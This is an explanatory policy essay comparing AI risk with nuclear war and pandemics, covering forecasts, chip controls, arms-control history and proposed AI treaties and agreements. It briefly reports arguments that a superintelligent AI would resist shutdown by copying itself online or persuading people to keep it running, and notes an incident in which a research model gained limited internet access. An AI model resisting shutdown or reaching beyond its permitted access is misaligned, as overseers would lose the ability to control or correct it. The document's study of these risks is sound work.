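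This overlap was prominent in an earlier RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the US government commissioned after Congress passed a law on catastrophic risks in 2022. The report listed the amplification of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change first among the most significant consequences of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, likewise warns that AI could help spread nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On this view, some of the work on AI safety is also work on preventing pandemics and war, so even people who doubt that AI could ever act against humanity on its own have a reason to give it priority.

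The size of the effect is uncertain. RAND researchers examined six ways AI might lead to a major war and concluded in 2025 that none was likely to start one directly. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis rather than escalate it, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight would still restrain them.

There is some experimental evidence on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is mildly good news about the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about the much more capable models released since, or about what a trained biologist could do with them.

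### Precedents

Nuclear war and pandemics have happened, so forecasters can start with how often they have occurred. Teams in the tournament estimated that, historically, a natural pathogen had about a 0.3% chance each year of killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. At that rate, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 would be over 20%. The superforecasters' median was only 3.63%, mostly because they expected modern medicine to keep reducing the danger, and this judgement affected their forecast far more than the historical rate did.

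The nuclear record is thinner. Participants could not agree whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, two events or none, because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more. Participants who gave higher forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses. Willis and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

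There is no historical rate for AI catastrophes. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about their likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling. They called the probability "deeply uncertain" and gave no number. The lack of evidence is the biggest difference between AI and the other two dangers, and it makes any precise estimate of the risk hard to defend, including a very low one.

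The difference is smaller for extinction than for catastrophe. No war or pandemic has come close to killing everyone, so researchers who study extinction from nuclear weapons or pathogens also have to rely on models and arguments. The risk of extinction from nuclear war depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter than like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. The comparison also fits the evidence, since nobody has observed a nuclear winter. RAND researchers disagree about how bad one could get. Willis and colleagues wrote that the ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in human extinction, and a year later Vermeer's team concluded that it probably would not.

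## Whether AI can be controlled and governed like the other two

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades without knowing how bad a nuclear winter would be. At the launch of the Statement, Hendrycks said AI might also require "ambitious global coordination," possibly with lessons from nuclear nonproliferation or pandemic prevention, The Spokesman-Review reported. Whether those lessons apply to AI depends on how similar the three dangers are in practice and how well governments have handled the two older ones.

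### How the three dangers differ

| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm | A decision to launch, a false alarm or an accident | Infection from animals, a laboratory leak or an attack | People who misuse AI, or AI that people cannot control |
| Who holds the means | Nine states | Nature, and a great many laboratories | A few companies; anyone with the hardware once a model is public |
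| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None for natural outbreaks; skill and some materials for engineered ones | Advanced chips |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure material and count missiles | Very hard, because vaccine and weapons work look alike | Possible for large data centres, very hard for algorithms |
| What stops the harm once it begins | Leaders can stop firing, but cannot recall a missile | Quarantine, vaccines and immunity | Switching the system off, if people still can |
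| What restraint costs | Little, since states can keep nuclear power | Some medical research | Benefits throughout the economy |

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three to control, because making their fissile material takes large, expensive plants that few states have. Pathogens are much harder to control, since they can arise naturally and spread on their own.

AI has something in common with both. Training one of the best models takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can afford, so at this stage AI is a bit like a nuclear program run by companies. But the trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and no government can find and delete every copy. The model is then harder to contain than plutonium and in some ways harder than a virus, because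 people do not become immune to it.

The row about stopping the harm is the most disputed. A company can switch off a model in its own data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligent AI would have strong reasons to prevent this, and could spread copies of itself online or persuade people to leave it running. This is plausible for a system far cleverer than people, but operators can shut down most AI in use today without resistance.

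### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Krueger told the Canadian committee that their supply chain is "extremely concentrated", which makes it possible to limit the means of building superintelligent AI. He would get rid of the chips and the factories that make them if no cheaper method worked. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also consider verification practical, because the chips are expensive and specialized and the most advanced models require thousands of them.

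The comparison with uranium has limits. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one. But the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls every year because researchers keep finding better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who needs ten times the computing power a treaty allows would fit under the limit in about 15 months. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

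Inspectors would also find it harder to tell what a chip is used for than what uranium is for. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. But the same chip can answer customers' questions and later train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues propose starting with constant physical access to the chips for inspectors, while engineers work on tamper-resistant devices that could monitor the chips' use.

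A company can also use chips in another country by renting them over the internet, which is impossible with enriched uranium. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US government tightened its export controls in November 2026 to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, there will be two supply chains to monitor, and export controls meant to exploit the concentration of the existing one will have encouraged China to build its own.

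Existing controls also have gaps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026).

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they go out of date within a few years. A country that lost access to new chips would gradually fall behind, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

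### Whether nuclear cooperation succeeded

Hendrycks had cited successful cooperation on nuclear war as the example for AI, and considerable evidence supports him. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every other country has agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Agreements between Washington and Moscow also helped cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

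Besides cooperation, fear of retaliation and luck probably played a large part in preventing nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually, and they warn that the long absence of nuclear war has made people behave as if deterrence will work forever.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew and built a bomb. Quartz described North Korea's expulsion of inspectors and departure from the IAEA as a major blow. It also reported that the agency's head complained in 2019 of struggling to keep up with inspections as budgets fell and nuclear technology became easier to get.

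The cooperation also came slowly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima and six years after the Cuban missile crisis. If AI develops as fast as most of the Statement's signers expect, governments will have less than 23 years to agree on how to control it.

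By 2026 much of the nuclear arms control system was in poor shape. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

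The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

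The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but in May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains that the United States insisted the document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president called the third failure "disastrous for this regime."

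That is probably too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and members still expressed general support for the treaty. The latest dispute was about Iran, which the IAEA's board had found in breach of its safeguards agreement. Verification had worked, but governments still disagreed violently about what to do next. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem when it first found a violation.

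Hendrycks was right that cooperation reduced the danger, but Russia had suspended its participation in New START three months before he spoke. The nuclear record is evidence that rivals can agree on limits and later let them lapse while the weapons remain.

### The record on pandemics

Pandemic agreements are weaker still. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program. Negotiators spent years on a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

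The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. The WHO cannot inspect a country without its consent or punish a government that fails to report. After COVID-19, its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 on issues such as prevention and fairer access to vaccines. They left the hardest issue to negotiate, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, for an annex that they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States left the organization in January 2026.

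Governments have done better when they agreed on a narrow task. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Everyone gained and nobody gave up an advantage, so it is a better precedent for joint research on AI safety than for a limit on AI itself. Schneier seems right that matching the effort on future pandemics would be a low bar.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear control

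In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy and secure them. Tracking the use of chips and electricity could help it find these projects. Smaller models would be exempt. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily.

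This agency would need much more power than the IAEA, which mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. The five recognized nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programs to it. The United States and China are both among the five, so an agency with the same limits would leave out the leading AI developers, which are based there.

OpenAI's leaders did not want to stop superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, set out what such a halt might involve. They quote the Statement as evidence that experts take the danger seriously.

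Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and required approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many ordinary businesses and universities.

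Because better algorithms could undermine these limits, the treaty would also ban some research. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers with a good idea are far easier to hide than a uranium plant. Scher and colleagues acknowledged other drawbacks, including lost benefits, leaked secrets and the end of the American lead. They believed the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

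Hendrycks took nuclear deterrence, rather than inspection, as his model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival use AI to take control of the world. It says rivals would sabotage any state that tried, starting with spying and cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and proposes combining it with tight control of chips.

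Deterrence of this kind requires each side to see what the other is doing, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. A government might take that risk if it saw the rival's AI improving itself rapidly, but deterrence could then start the war it was meant to prevent.

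A deeper objection to relying on fear comes from Tan (2026). Mutual assured destruction works because a government that holds its fire can usually expect to avoid the catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan uses a mathematical model to argue that restraint offers no such assurance in a race to build AI. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument.

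Suppose that the first country to deploy a powerful AI has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. That country can expect to gain 80 from the prize and lose 200 from the disaster, or −120 overall. The country that waits gets no prize and still expects to lose 200. Both would be better off if neither deployed. But a country that is sure its rival will go ahead prefers −120 to −200, so it tries to deploy first. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the expected totals become −1,920 for the first country and −2,000 for the other. The gap is still 80, so the greater danger gives neither country a reason to wait.

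The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the stage before a race begins and found that both sides can hold back if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first. An agreement that assured each side that the other was waiting could therefore work, and would be much easier to reach before a race than during one. Tan also suggests sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for harm. Sharing seems more promising, since no court could collect damages from a superpower.

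### What governments have agreed on AI

Some leaders took up the Statement quickly. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech the next month. In November, at a summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on AI.

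Three years later, the agreements are more specific but still voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Outside auditors would be a real step toward verification, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January.

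Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

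The United States and China, the two most important governments for controlling AI, have at least been talking. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would be extremely difficult to verify, because an inspector who can count missile silos cannot see whether an officer considered a computer's advice or just approved it.

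The other initiatives that month were appeals. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incident reporting and independent checks.

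AI has nothing like the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA. Agreements on AI are closer to those on pandemics, which rely mostly on countries to report honestly, but they are even weaker because they are not binding under international law.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop development, at least for a while, despite the common claim that competition makes any pause impossible. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has since built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

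But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI chose when it began and ended. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the United States could stop on its own for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so OpenAI lost little of its lead over China in 11 days. Competitors would overtake a company that stopped for years unless they stopped too, and the company would need some way of knowing that they had.
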